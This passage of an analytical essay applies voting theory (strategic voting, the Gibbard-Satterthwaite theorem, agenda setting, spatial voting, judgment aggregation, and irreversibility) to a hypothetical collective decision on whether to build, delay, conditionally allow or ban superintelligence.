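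In the second example, Build wins with 35 votes when the full list is offered, Conditional wins with 68 when Build is left off, and Never wins with 65 when the list has only Build and Never. A majority prefers the first list to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so voters would face the same cycle in choosing a list as in choosing an option.

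## When does it pay to vote against one's real ranking?

Even when the list of options and the order of voting are fixed, voters can sometimes get a better result by voting against their real ranking, which is called strategic voting. The first example has opportunities for this under several voting methods, even though it has a clear majority winner, Conditional.

### False ballots in the first example

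In instant-runoff voting, each voter ranks all the options. If no option has more than half of the first choices, the option with the fewest drops out, and each of its ballots goes to the next remaining option on that ballot. The count repeats until an option has a majority.

| Round | Honest ballots | Four Never voters put Conditional first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never 35, Build 28, Delay 20, Conditional 17 | Never 31, Build 28, Conditional 21, Delay 20 |
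| 2 | Delay 37, Never 35, Build 28 | Conditional 41, Never 31, Build 28 |
| 3 | Delay 65, Never 35 | Conditional 69, Never 31 |

If everyone votes honestly, Delay wins because Conditional drops out first. If four of the 35 Never voters move Conditional to the top of their ballots, Delay drops out first instead, and Conditional wins. All 35 prefer that result and give up nothing, because Never loses either way.

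Under the Borda count, the 28 voters who want to build now can get a result they prefer by misreporting their rankings. With three points for a first place and none for a last place, Conditional beats Delay by 189 to 185 if everyone votes sincerely. The Build voters prefer Delay to Conditional. If five of them move Conditional from third place to last, below Never, it loses five points and Delay wins by 185 to 184.

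Other voters can do the same. If two Never voters respond by putting Delay last, Conditional wins again, 184 to 183. If each of the 100 voters puts last whichever of Conditional and Delay they like less, Never wins with 187 points, followed by Build with 176, Conditional with 121 and Delay with 116. The two compromises finish at the bottom because every voter ranked one of them last, and 48 voters get the option they like least. Borda said he intended his method only for honest people.

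Pairwise voting is harder to manipulate here, but not impossible. If all 28 Build voters put Conditional last, Conditional still beats Delay 52 to 48 and Delay still beats Never 65 to 35, but Never now beats Conditional 63 to 37. The ballots then contain a majority cycle that doesn't exist in the voters' real preferences.

Whether this helps the 28 depends on how the group breaks circles. The Minimax method picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Here that is Delay, which loses only to Conditional, by four votes, so the 28 get their second choice instead of their third. But Never, their last choice, wins if the group compares the options in the order Conditional, Delay, Never, Build. The 28 also have to act together, because it takes 16 of them to create the circle and 18 to make Delay win under Minimax.

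According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dowding and van Hees distinguish sincere manipulation, which they don't find troubling, from insincere manipulation. The four Never voters in the instant runoff are manipulating sincerely, because they prefer the compromise they support to the likely winner. The Build voters pretend to prefer a permanent ban to a conditional one, so their manipulation is insincere.

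Strategic voting can still do damage when voters mean well. Under plurality voting, the 17 who want Conditional might decide it has no chance and vote for Delay, which would beat Never by 37 to 35. They would prefer that result to Never, but they would have abandoned an option that beats all the others in pairwise votes. The published result would also show no support for Conditional. Conitzer and Walsh explain in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that a popular option can lose merely because people expect it to lose, and that afterwards nobody can tell how popular it was.

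### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A better method can't remove every such opening. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. Their theorem concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings into a winner without using chance. It shows that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted rankings: the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
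- A single winner: it always picks exactly one option.
- At least three possible winners: for each of three or more options, some combination of ballots makes it win.
- No dictator: there is no voter who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
- Strategy-proofness: no voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking, whatever the other ballots are.

With only two options, majority rule meets the other four conditions. It also works with more options if everyone's ranking is single-peaked along the same line and the rule accepts only such rankings. But Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting all other ballots just forces some people to misreport their rankings. In the second example, the 32 voters who rank Never first and Build second would have to do so in order to vote.

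Nobody gains by lying if the group draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. In the first example, this would give Build a 28% chance of winning, even though 72 of the 100 voters would rather wait. Lying also gains nothing if the group draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Conditional would then win half of the time, Delay a third and Never a sixth, while Build would always lose. Gibbard later proved that every strategy-proof rule using chance is a lottery over rules in which either at most one person's vote matters or only two options can win. Governments seem very unlikely to leave a decision about superintelligence to either kind of rule.

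### Why it follows from Arrow's theorem

Four Never voters changed the instant-runoff result by casting false ballots, and five Build voters changed the Borda result the same way. In both cases the winner changed from one of Conditional and Delay to the other, even though the Never voters still ranked Conditional above Delay and the Build voters still ranked Delay above Conditional. Arrow's independence condition rules this out, because it makes the group's order of two options depend only on how each voter orders those two.

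A rule that produced a group ranking and satisfied independence would remove these opportunities for strategic voting, but Arrow's theorem shows that it would have to violate another of his conditions. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence but does not guarantee a consistent ranking. It becomes vulnerable to strategic voting when the group needs a way to break circles in the majority preferences.

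The theorem follows from Arrow's by turning a rule that picks winners into one that ranks options. Suppose a rule for picking winners is strategy-proof and any of the four options can win. We can rank Build against Never by moving both to the top of every ballot while keeping each voter's order of the two. The rule must then pick one of them, and we rank that one higher.

Suppose a voter ranks Delay and Conditional below Build and Never, and swapping only those lower two changes the winner from Build to Never. If the voter prefers Never to Build, someone whose true ranking is the old ballot would gain by submitting the new one, and if the voter prefers Build, someone whose true ranking is the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one. A strategy-proof rule allows neither, so the order of the lower options can't affect the winner, and the group ranking satisfies independence. It also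 respects unanimity, and a little more work shows that it is transitive. By Arrow's theorem it has a dictator, whose favourite always wins under the original rule too.

Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) also relies on Arrow's theorem, but proves a more general result about games, so it doesn't need to define what counts as a voting system or an honest vote. Nipkow's *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs in which the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is a corollary of Arrow's.

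The theorem shows that some voter will sometimes have a reason to lie, but not how often, how much they would gain, or whether they would notice.

### Voting by looking ahead

When a group takes several votes in a row, a voter may want to support an option because of what it leads to. Robin Farquharson gave the first systematic account of this in 1969 and called it sophisticated voting. His method repeatedly eliminates each voter's inferior strategies, which is impractical with more than a few voters or options. *A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures* (McKelvey and Niemi, 1978) presents a much easier method that starts from the last vote and works backwards.

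Take the second example under the amendment procedure, in which the winner of each vote meets the next option, with the order Conditional, Build, Never, Delay. Sincere voters end up with Delay. Far-sighted voters who know one another's rankings would reason as follows:

1. In the final vote, one option meets Delay, and there is nothing left to look ahead to. Conditional would beat Delay 100 to 0 and Build would beat it 67 to 33, but Never would lose 32 to 68. So sending Never to the final vote really means choosing Delay.
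2. In the second vote, Never meets the winner of the first. If that is Build, the real choice is between Build and Delay, and Build wins 67 to 33. If it is Conditional, the real choice is between Conditional and Delay, and Conditional wins 100 to 0.
3. In the first vote, Build therefore leads to Build and Conditional leads to Conditional. Build wins 67 to 33.

Build wins instead of Delay. Only the 32 people who want a permanent ban change their votes. In the second vote they support Build over Never, their favourite, because they can see that Never would lose to Delay, which they like least. A reporter who saw only that vote would conclude that they had changed their minds about a ban.

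Build wins even though 65 voters prefer Never to Build. The 33 who want Conditional and the 32 who want Never could pass a permanent ban together. But the 33 would have to promise to support the ban in the final vote, when they could get Delay, which they prefer, and the 32 would have to trust that promise. A side agreement with penalties might solve this, but a private assurance between diplomats probably wouldn't.

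Looking ahead also changes which position on the agenda is best. Over all 24 orders in the second example, far-sighted voters choose Build 12 times, Conditional 6 times, Never 6 times and Delay not at all. They never choose the last option on the agenda, whereas sincere voters often do. If Build comes last, for instance, far-sighted voters always choose Never. Miller (1988) writes in *Voting* that a late position generally helps an option when voters are sincere and hurts it when they are far-sighted.

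Far-sighted voting is in some ways an improvement, since here it prevents the group from choosing Delay when everyone prefers Conditional. Miller notes that in any series of two-way votes, far-sighted voters choose the majority winner if there is one. In the first example, sincere voters who accept or reject Conditional, then Delay, then Build, then Never end up with Never. Far-sighted voters know that rejecting Conditional would lead to Delay, so 52 of them accept Conditional in the first vote.

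### Amendments meant to fail, and allies who want opposite things

A wrecking amendment changes a proposal so that it will lose. The amendment's supporters vote for a text they dislike because they expect others to reject it later.

Suppose that, in the first example, the proposal is a conditional ban and that building continues if it fails. A simple majority can amend the text, but adopting it takes two thirds. If everyone votes sincerely, an amendment to make the ban permanent fails by 35 to 65, and the conditional ban then passes with 72 votes. But if the 28 voters who want to build vote for the amendment, it passes 63 to 37. The permanent ban then gets only 52 votes, so building continues.

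The 35 who want a permanent ban could prevent this if 14 of them voted against the amendment. But a government that had promised its citizens a permanent ban would find it awkward to vote against making the ban permanent. The tactic is also risky for the 28. If adoption needed only a simple majority, the permanent ban would pass 52 to 48, and they would have helped produce the result they like least.

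Something similar seems to have happened in the Swiss chamber that represents the cantons, according to Kleiner and Moldovanu's *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*. The members were deciding how pensions should treat married women. They first chose a radical reform over a moderate one by 24 to 19, then rejected the radical reform in favour of the existing system by 30 to 13. At least 11 of the 24 must have stopped supporting the radical reform between the two votes. Sincere voters would not do that if the options lie on a line from no reform to radical reform. A detailed study of the case concluded that the moderate reform was the majority winner.

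In Sweden, a similar tactic backfired. Parliament was deciding whether to give a riflemen's association 500,000 crowns, 470,000 crowns or nothing. The Social Democrats' first choice was no grant, followed by the smaller grant and then the larger. After "no grant" lost in one chamber, 36 of their 39 members there abstained in the next vote and let the larger grant win. They may have hoped the larger grant would be easier to beat in the joint vote with the other chamber, which had chosen no grant. The larger grant won that vote too, 197 to 168.

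Delay is especially likely to attract allies who want opposite things. In the first example, three of the 35 Never voters, who would rather live under Conditional than Delay, might expect a serious accident before the next vote to persuade people to ban superintelligence permanently. If those three vote for Delay, it beats Conditional by 51 to 49. Most of the 28 Build voters who also back Delay might expect to win the next vote because the technology will have proved useful by then. The two groups can't both be right about the next vote, but the result would look like a majority that simply wanted more time. The UN majority for postponing the cloning debate was similarly mixed, and included Belgium even though it had its own draft before the committee.

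### Do voters know enough to do this?

A common reply is that strategic voting needs information and calculations beyond most voters. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) gives this some support. It shows that under many common rules, a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no false ballot that sometimes gives a better result than an honest one and never gives a worse one.

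Finding a false ballot that helps is not much of an obstacle with only four options, because a computer can try all 24 rankings almost instantly. Voters also don't need complete information about the other ballots. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 small neural networks to cast one vote each in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. In two of their three models of voters' preferences, large enough networks learned to gain from false ballots under all eight voting methods tested, even when given only the winner of each pairwise vote, which polls can estimate.

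The Borda count was easy to exploit, instant-runoff voting was fairly resistant, and Minimax and a related method, Split Cycle, were the most resistant overall. Under the third model, which places voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks couldn't gain anything against Minimax or Split Cycle. Holliday and colleagues conclude that, at least in that model, chances to create a false circle are rare and hard to learn to exploit. But each network controlled only one vote, whereas the false circle in the first example needs 16 voters acting together.

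Voters acting as a group can manipulate a vote in more ways than individuals can, even with less information. In *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) study groups that know their own members' rankings but not how outsiders will vote. They call a joint false ballot obvious if it rules out a result that every member ranks below all the results still possible, or makes possible a result that every member ranks above anything honest voting could produce.

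Some voting rules always elect an option that more than half of the voters rank first. Under such a rule, in an election with 100 voters and four options, no bloc of fewer than 50 has an obvious manipulation, but some bloc of 50 or 51 does. In the first example, if the 35 Never voters and the 17 Conditional voters all put Conditional first, it has 52 first choices and wins whatever the other 48 voters do, so the bloc is sure to avoid Delay and Build.

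Evidence from real votes is mixed. Bredereck and colleagues found in real voting data that successfully manipulating parliamentary procedures takes, on average, more than half of the voters. But they note that parliaments' voting records allow good predictions and that parties often vote as blocs. Kleiner and Moldovanu cite several systematic studies that found that strategic voting is rare in legislatures. One explanation is that legislators have to justify their votes to the people who elected them.

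In a worldwide referendum, a single voter would rarely gain by misreporting a ranking, since one vote among billions has almost no chance of changing the result. Campaigns could still tell millions of supporters how to fill in their ballots, as parties do in some countries. A vote among governments looks much more vulnerable to strategic voting. States announce their positions in speeches, sponsor drafts and vote by roll call, and they employ diplomats to estimate how others will vote. They also negotiate in groups, as the Islamic Conference did in the cloning debate, although one of its members, Uganda, opposed the group's motion. That motion passed by a single vote, and even a very small group can change a result that close.

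Strategic voting would favor better-informed governments at the expense of the others. Conitzer and Walsh count this among its main harms, along with the effort everyone wastes on it. A small state with two or three diplomats in New York would be less able to foresee that voting for a permanent ban could result in no ban at all.

The order in which a group votes on its options can reduce the incentive to vote insincerely. Kleiner and Moldovanu prove that if preferences are single-peaked and the group votes by simple majority on the most extreme options first, sincere voting is the best strategy whatever people believe about one another. Germany's parliament used this order in 2008 to choose among four policies on stem-cell research, from a ban to complete liberalisation. It rejected both extremes and then adopted a partial liberalisation by 346 votes to 228. Of the 546 members who voted yes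 or no every time, 539 voted in a pattern consistent with sincere voting.

This is encouraging for a vote on superintelligence, where the four options are rather similar and the vote could also begin with the extremes. But it would protect honest voters only if nearly everyone placed the options on the same line, and those who fear a licensing monopoly more than an open race do not.

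## Can a majority agree on the conditions for building, and on whether they are met?

If Conditional wins, the group still has to write the conditions and later judge whether they hold. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and for strong public buy-in, but it doesn't specify how broad the consensus or how strong the buy-in must be. People who voted for Conditional could disagree about either.

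### Writing the conditions

Suppose the group scores the strictness of each condition from 0 to 10. On the safety scale, 0 means accepting the developer's word that the system is safe, and 10 means requiring a proof that nobody could realistically supply. On the public scale, 0 means no approval is needed, and 10 means everyone in the world must agree. A package is a pair of scores, so (5, 3) combines a moderately strict safety test with a lenient requirement for public support.

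Three equal groups of voters want different packages:

- The Light group wants (0, 0), because it accepts conditions only as a formality.
- The Safety group wants (10, 0), because it thinks popularity can't make a machine safe.
- The Consent group wants (5, 8), because it thinks a decision this large needs the agreement of most of the people it affects.

Each group prefers whichever package is nearer its favourite in a straight line. The distance between (a, b) and (c, d) is √((a − c)² + (b − d)²). Starting from (5, 3), four majority votes go as follows:

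| Package | Distance for Light | Distance for Safety | Distance for Consent | Who prefers it to the package above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 5.83 | 5.83 | 5.00 | |
| (5, 0) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 | Light and Safety |
| (7.5, 3) | 8.08 | 3.91 | 5.59 | Safety and Consent |
| (2.5, 3.5) | 4.30 | 8.28 | 5.15 | Light and Consent |
| (5, 3) | 5.83 | 5.83 | 5.00 | Safety and Consent |

The last vote returns the voters to the package they started with. The votes go in a circle because a package can change on both scales at once. On either scale alone, every group's preferences are single-peaked and there is a majority winner. Nobody here has an unusual ranking like that of the voters who put Never first and Build second.

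### When is a package stable?

In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when an option of this kind can survive every challenge. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) gives the condition in geometric form, for an odd number of voters who each prefer whichever package is closer to their favourite. A median line is a line across the chart with no more than half of the voters' favourites on either side, and there is one for every angle. A package is unbeaten exactly when every median line passes through it. If a median line misses the package, a majority of voters have their favourites on or beyond that line, and moving the package slightly towards the line brings it closer to all of those favourites.

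If each group counts as one voter, each side of the triangle joining the groups' favourites is a median line. No point lies on all three sides, so no package is stable. If the Consent group's favourite were (5, 0) instead, the three favourites would lie on one line and (5, 0) would beat every other package.

A larger electorate doesn't make the condition easier to satisfy. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends the condition to a continuous spread of voters. For any range of directions, as many voters must want to move the package in those directions as in the opposite ones. Real opinion would almost never balance so exactly. *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule* (Kramer, 1973) shows that "even a very modest degree of heterogeneity of tastes" violates the usual conditions for stability when there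 are several scales.

If no package is stable, a chain of majority votes generally leads from almost any package to almost any other, including ones that every voter likes less than the first. McKelvey (1979) proves this in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, assuming only that preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide, even locally.

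Three votes are enough to show this here:

1. From (5, 3), the Light and Safety groups move to (5, 0), as before.
2. The Light and Consent groups then prefer (0, 2), which cuts their distances from 5.00 to 2.00 and from 8.00 to 7.81.
3. The Safety and Consent groups then prefer (10, 10), which cuts theirs from 10.20 to 10.00 and from 7.81 to 5.39.

The voters now require an impossible proof and the consent of everyone on Earth before superintelligence can be built. They have in effect chosen Never, even though all three groups preferred the original package.

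### How worrying is this?

McKelvey's theorem shows that such a path exists, but somebody has to find it and persuade voters to follow it. Feld and colleagues note that the person who sets the agenda must know everyone's preferences and be free to propose as many packages as needed, however far apart. Voters must also vote sincerely and act on tiny differences. In the third vote above, the Safety group abandons (0, 2) for (10, 10) to get 0.2 closer to its favourite. In practice, it would probably refuse to swap one terrible package for another.

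Ordinary rules of procedure can help too. If the last remaining proposal must be put to a final vote against the existing text, (10, 10) can't replace (5, 3), because everyone would vote against it. Voters who look ahead would also avoid (10, 10) if the chair had to announce the whole agenda in advance.

How far the package can drift depends on how close the voters are to having a stable package. Feld and colleagues measure this with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line. A single vote can move the package further from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. In the example the radius is about 2.8, which is large on a ten-point scale. If the Consent group wanted (5, 1) instead of (5, 8), the radius would be about 0.5, and moving the package from the yolk's centre to (10, 10) would take at least 11 votes.

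Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most electorates, so results should usually fall near the middle. This is a good reply for a referendum with billions of varied voters, but a weaker one for a negotiation among three blocs of countries, because a few well-separated groups produce a large yolk.

Looking ahead gives voters less protection against the single proposer whom Ali and colleagues study. With three or more scales, that proposer can almost always get their favourite package, but with one or two there is typically no such guarantee. The Statement has two conditions, so somebody who wants more control over the result could add a third, such as how widely developers must share the profits, even if nobody had been arguing about it.

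Another response is to vote on one scale at a time, which Shepsle (1979) examines in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*. The favourites on the safety scale are 0, 5 and 10, so the median voter wants 5. On the public scale they are 0, 0 and 8, so the median is 0. The result is (5, 0), which sets public approval at 0 even though it mattered most to the Consent group. This result is stable as long as nobody may propose changing both scores together.

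But the result depends on how the chair divides the package into questions. The chair could ask how demanding the two conditions should be in total, and then how much stricter the safety test should be than the public one. The voters' favourite totals are 0, 10 and 13, with a median of 10. Their favourite differences are 0, 10 and −3, with a median of 0. Together, these medians give the package (5, 5), so the required level of public approval rises from 0 to 5 although no voter has changed their mind. Dividing the package stops the circle, but whoever words the two questions gains some of the power that the chair had before.

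The group could also adopt the average of everyone's proposals instead of taking a majority vote. Lorenz and Neumann (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics and Collective Decisions*, note that groups rarely use averaging, although it always gives an answer. Here the average is about (5, 2.7). Two of the three groups would prefer (5, 0) to this average, and the Consent group could raise the public score to 3.3 by pretending to want 10 instead of 8. Even so, averaging seems reasonable for setting a threshold, where a number between two proposals makes sense.

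### Judging whether the conditions hold

Suppose the group has somehow fixed the conditions, and some years later it has to decide whether they hold. One third of the voters think both do, one third see a scientific consensus but no strong public buy-in, and one third see public buy-in but no consensus:

| Voters | Scientific consensus? | Public buy-in? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
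| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two thirds of voters think there is a consensus, two thirds think there is public buy-in, and two thirds think the conditions don't both hold. Each voter's opinions are consistent, but the three majority opinions can't all be true.

The problem first attracted attention in law. A court may have to find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges can split so that a majority accepts each point but a majority rejects liability. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma. It can't arise here if everyone who thinks there is public buy-in also thinks there is a scientific consensus, because any majority that accepts public buy-in then accepts both conditions. Most people may well think this way, since they are unlikely to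 support a machine that scientists consider dangerous. But if the companies' products were popular enough, many voters could see strong public support while scientists still disagreed.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. Take at least two voters and a list of statements that includes P, Q, "P and Q", and the denial of "P and Q". No rule for turning individual judgments into group judgments can meet all of these conditions:

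- Universal domain: the rule accepts every combination of consistent and complete individual judgments.
- Collective rationality: the group accepts every statement or its denial, never both, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

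The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that whether the group accepts a statement depends only on how many people accept it. In the table, "there is a consensus", "there is public buy-in" and "they don't both hold" each have the support of two thirds of the voters. The group must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it rejects all three, it rejects "they don't both hold", so it must accept that both conditions hold. It must then accept each condition, but it has just rejected both.

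The same argument works for any odd number of voters above three if we add pairs in which one person accepts both conditions and the other accepts neither. With an even number, it is enough that half think both conditions hold and half think they don't.

This resembles Arrow's theorem because a majority circle is also a set of majority judgments that contradict one another, such as "Build is better than Conditional", "Conditional is better than Never" and "Never is better than Build". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's result for rankings without ties is a special case of a later, more general theorem about judgments.

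### One vote on each condition, or one vote on both?

The usual solution is to give up systematicity and treat some statements differently from others. The group can vote separately on whether each condition is met and lift the ban if both votes pass, or it can vote once on whether both conditions are met. In the example, separate votes lift the ban, but a single vote keeps it.

People who want to build always have reason to prefer separate votes. Anyone who thinks both conditions hold also thinks each one holds, so whenever a single vote would lift the ban, honest separate votes would lift it too. Separate votes can also lift the ban when a single vote would not. Opponents of building therefore benefit from the single vote. They would probably say the group should judge the whole situation, while supporters would say it should respect its own findings on each condition.

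Separate votes become more permissive as the list of conditions grows. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities think that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss of pay is bearable, but each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so nobody favours the sacrifice. The Statement's first condition could similarly be split into two, because it requires development to be both safe and controllable. Public support would then be a third condition. If a different third of the voters doubts each condition, all three pass by two to one, and separate votes would lift the ban although every voter thinks it should stay.

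Voters who foresee this outcome could vote strategically. In the original example, someone who sees a scientific consensus but no public buy-in might vote "no" on both conditions to keep the ban. If all of these voters, a third of the electorate, did so, the consensus condition would fail by two to one, and the official record would show that most voters saw no scientific consensus when in fact most did. A single vote on whether to keep the ban would give them no reason to misstate their views.

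A serious argument for separate votes is that they can make better use of what people know. Suppose both conditions hold, and each voter has a 60% chance of judging each one correctly, all independently. About 60% of voters will accept each condition, but only 36% will accept both, so a large electorate would almost certainly get the right answer from separate votes and the wrong one from a single vote. If only one condition holds, either method would almost certainly keep the ban. This argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter if the voters are better than random and their errors are independent.

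The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theorem's assumptions "highly idealistic", and they fit this case badly. Voters would get their opinions about safety from the same few companies, scientists and news reports, so they could easily share a mistake. If 60% wrongly believed that superintelligence was safe and 60% rightly believed that it had public support, separate votes on the two conditions would lift the ban. A single vote on whether to lift the ban would keep it as long as fewer than half believed that both conditions were met. So people who fear a premature launch much more than an unnecessary wait should prefer the single vote, even though it will sometimes keep a ban too long.

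A high threshold also removes the contradiction. List and Pettit show that a group judging three statements can't contradict itself if it accepts only those with more than two thirds of the votes. In the example, each majority has exactly two thirds, so the group reaches no view on either condition or on the conclusion. The ban then continues by default, which seems acceptable for a technology that might kill everyone, although it again favours one side.

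The order of the votes can also change the result, even if nobody changes their mind between them. Suppose the group votes on scientific consensus one year and on public buy-in the next, and treats each result as settled. It accepts that both conditions hold, so it must lift the ban. If it instead votes first on whether both conditions hold, the majority votes no. If it then accepts that there is a scientific consensus, it must conclude, to stay consistent, that public buy-in is missing, although two thirds of the voters think otherwise.

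### Leaving the science to experts

Few voters can judge whether scientists have reached a consensus, so the group might ask a panel of experts to decide that question and let the public vote only on buy-in. If both answers are yes, the ban ends. The contradiction disappears because nobody votes on the combined question.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an existing body, could judge whether the conditions are met. The UN General Assembly set it up with 40 independent experts from all regions. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that stopping a security breach by AI agents at OpenAI was no assurance that people can reliably keep AI agents under control.

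However, Dietrich and List (2007) prove in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* that if a rule accepts every combination of judgments and gives two separate groups the final say on one connected question each, it must sometimes either contradict itself or overrule a unanimous judgment. Suppose experts decide whether there is a consensus, and everybody else decides whether there is public buy-in. If every expert sees a consensus but no buy-in, and everybody else sees buy-in but no consensus, the rule lifts the ban even though nobody thinks both conditions are met.

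A defender could reply that the rule is working as intended. The public thinks the conditions don't both hold only because it disagrees with the experts about science, and the panel was meant to stop such opinions from deciding the matter. If people accepted the panel's finding, their unanimous objection would disappear. This is a good reply if people trust the panel, but if they don't, ending the ban against everyone's judgment would have little legitimacy, even if the rules allowed it.

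The panel can also face the discursive dilemma itself. A system with good intentions that nobody could switch off might be safe but not controllable, and a system that obeyed a dictator might be controllable but not safe. Suppose 14 of the 40 experts think development will be both safe and controllable, 13 think it will be only safe, and 13 think it will be only controllable. Then 27 think it will be safe and 27 think it will be controllable, but 26 think it won't be both.

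The experts could instead state probabilities, which the panel would average. If everyone in the last example is certain of their answers, the averages are 67.5% for safe, 67.5% for controllable and 35% for both, which are consistent. Averaging satisfies conditions much like those that are impossible to meet with yes-or-no judgments. But someone must still decide how high the probability has to be before building can start, and that depends on how much risk is acceptable as well as on the science.

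Much of the dispute would shift to who sits on the panel. Imagine 100 scientists, of whom 60 work with AI companies and 40 don't. If 50 of the 60 and 12 of the 40 think superintelligence will be safe, that is 83% of those who work with the companies, 30% of those who don't, and 62% overall. A government could get any of these results by choosing whom to put on the panel, and could defend each choice. People who work with the companies know the systems best but have the most to gain from building them.

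The word "consensus" is just as open to interpretation. On a panel of 40, it could mean 21 members, 30 or all of them. The rule must also say how to count experts who don't know, and there are likely to be many. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying in July that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. By that account, the first condition isn't met today. But the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) describes the same panel as warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric, so both sides could already quote the panel.

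Public buy-in is no easier to certify. Hardin's press release for the Statement quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. A company could reply that only 30% chose "Never" in the institute's own poll. Neither figure measures how many people would support building superintelligence once scientists agreed it was safe, which is what the second condition seems to require.

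The group could reduce these disputes by choosing the experts, the threshold and the poll question long before anyone knows the answers. But many prominent experts have already publicly taken a side, so governments could predict fairly well how a proposed panel would vote.

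## What changes when building cannot be undone and delay reopens the vote?

If the group decides that the conditions hold and is wrong, it may not get another vote. Arrow's theorem and the other results so far treat each option as final. Of the four options, only Build might be. Delay and Conditional leave the question open, and even Never lasts only until somebody repeals it. The US Congress, for instance, could pass an ordinary law to repeal the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose.

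A vote to build can also be reversed at first, because a later vote could stop the companies before they build a superintelligence. But once they build one that people can't switch off, no vote can remove it, and nobody will be left to vote if it kills everyone.

### A vote for Delay is a bet on the next vote

A voter can't sensibly rank Delay without guessing what the next vote will decide. Suppose today's choice is between Conditional and Delay, and everyone expects the vote after the delay to be between Build and Never. Two groups score the final results from 0 to 10:

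| Voters | Build | Conditional | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of Build | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Supporters of Never | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Supporters of Build prefer Delay to Conditional if they think Build has more than a 40% chance of winning the next vote, and supporters of Never prefer Delay to Conditional if they think that chance is below 40%. If Build's supporters put the chance at 70% and Never's supporters put it at 30%, both groups vote for Delay. In the first example, these groups would be the 28 and the 35, a majority of 63.

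No shared forecast could make both groups prefer Delay, so their agreement is spurious and at least one of them has misjudged the odds.

### Asking the same question every year

If Build is irreversible, its supporters need to win only once, while its opponents have to win every time. Suppose each yearly vote has a chance p of approving Build, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the first n votes approves it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

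| Chance per vote | After 10 votes | After 20 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 88% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% |

If each vote has a 10% chance of approving Build, approval is more likely than not by the seventh vote, even though any one vote will probably reject it. This depends on Build being irreversible. If later votes could undo it, also with a 10% chance at each vote, the chance that Build was in force would be 45% after ten votes and 49% after twenty, and would never exceed 50%. The chance of repealing a ban accumulates in the same way. A ban intended to be permanent, with a 1% chance of repeal each year, has a 61% chance of lasting fifty years.

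The assumption that the votes are independent is very doubtful, because mostly the same people vote each year and they don't form new opinions at random. Suppose the yearly chance of approving Build is either 1% or 19%, and nobody knows which. If both are equally likely, the first vote still has a 10% chance of approving Build, but the chance that at least one vote approves it is only 49% over ten votes and 58% over twenty. If opinions never changed at all, twenty votes would be no more likely to approve Build than one.

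Opinion could also move steadily in one direction. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's view that, if progress is gradual, the dangers will become visible in existing systems, making a US–China agreement not to build superintelligence more plausible. New medicines from weaker AI could instead increase support for building it. So the 65% and 88% show that a small chance of choosing to build at each vote offers little protection if the votes continue for long enough, but they are not forecasts.

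### When people learn by waiting

The main reason to delay is to learn something before the next vote. The option to wait can't hurt a person deciding alone, because they can ignore it. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) shows that this option can hurt a group.

In this model, an odd number of voters decide on a project over two periods. In each period the project runs, it costs every voter c, which is between 0 and 1, and gives a benefit of 1 to each voter who is a winner in that period. Whether a voter is a winner is random and independent across people and periods. At the first vote, voters know whether they are winners in the first period but not in the second. A project that starts in the first period also runs in the second. If the group waits, everyone learns whether they are winners in the second period and votes again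 under the same threshold. Voters can't pay each other or bind the next vote.

In a large electorate with a cost of 0.8 and a 50% chance of being a winner, someone who wins in the first period gains 0.2 then but expects to lose 0.3 in the second. Starting now is therefore worth −0.1 to them. If this were the only vote, everyone would reject the project.

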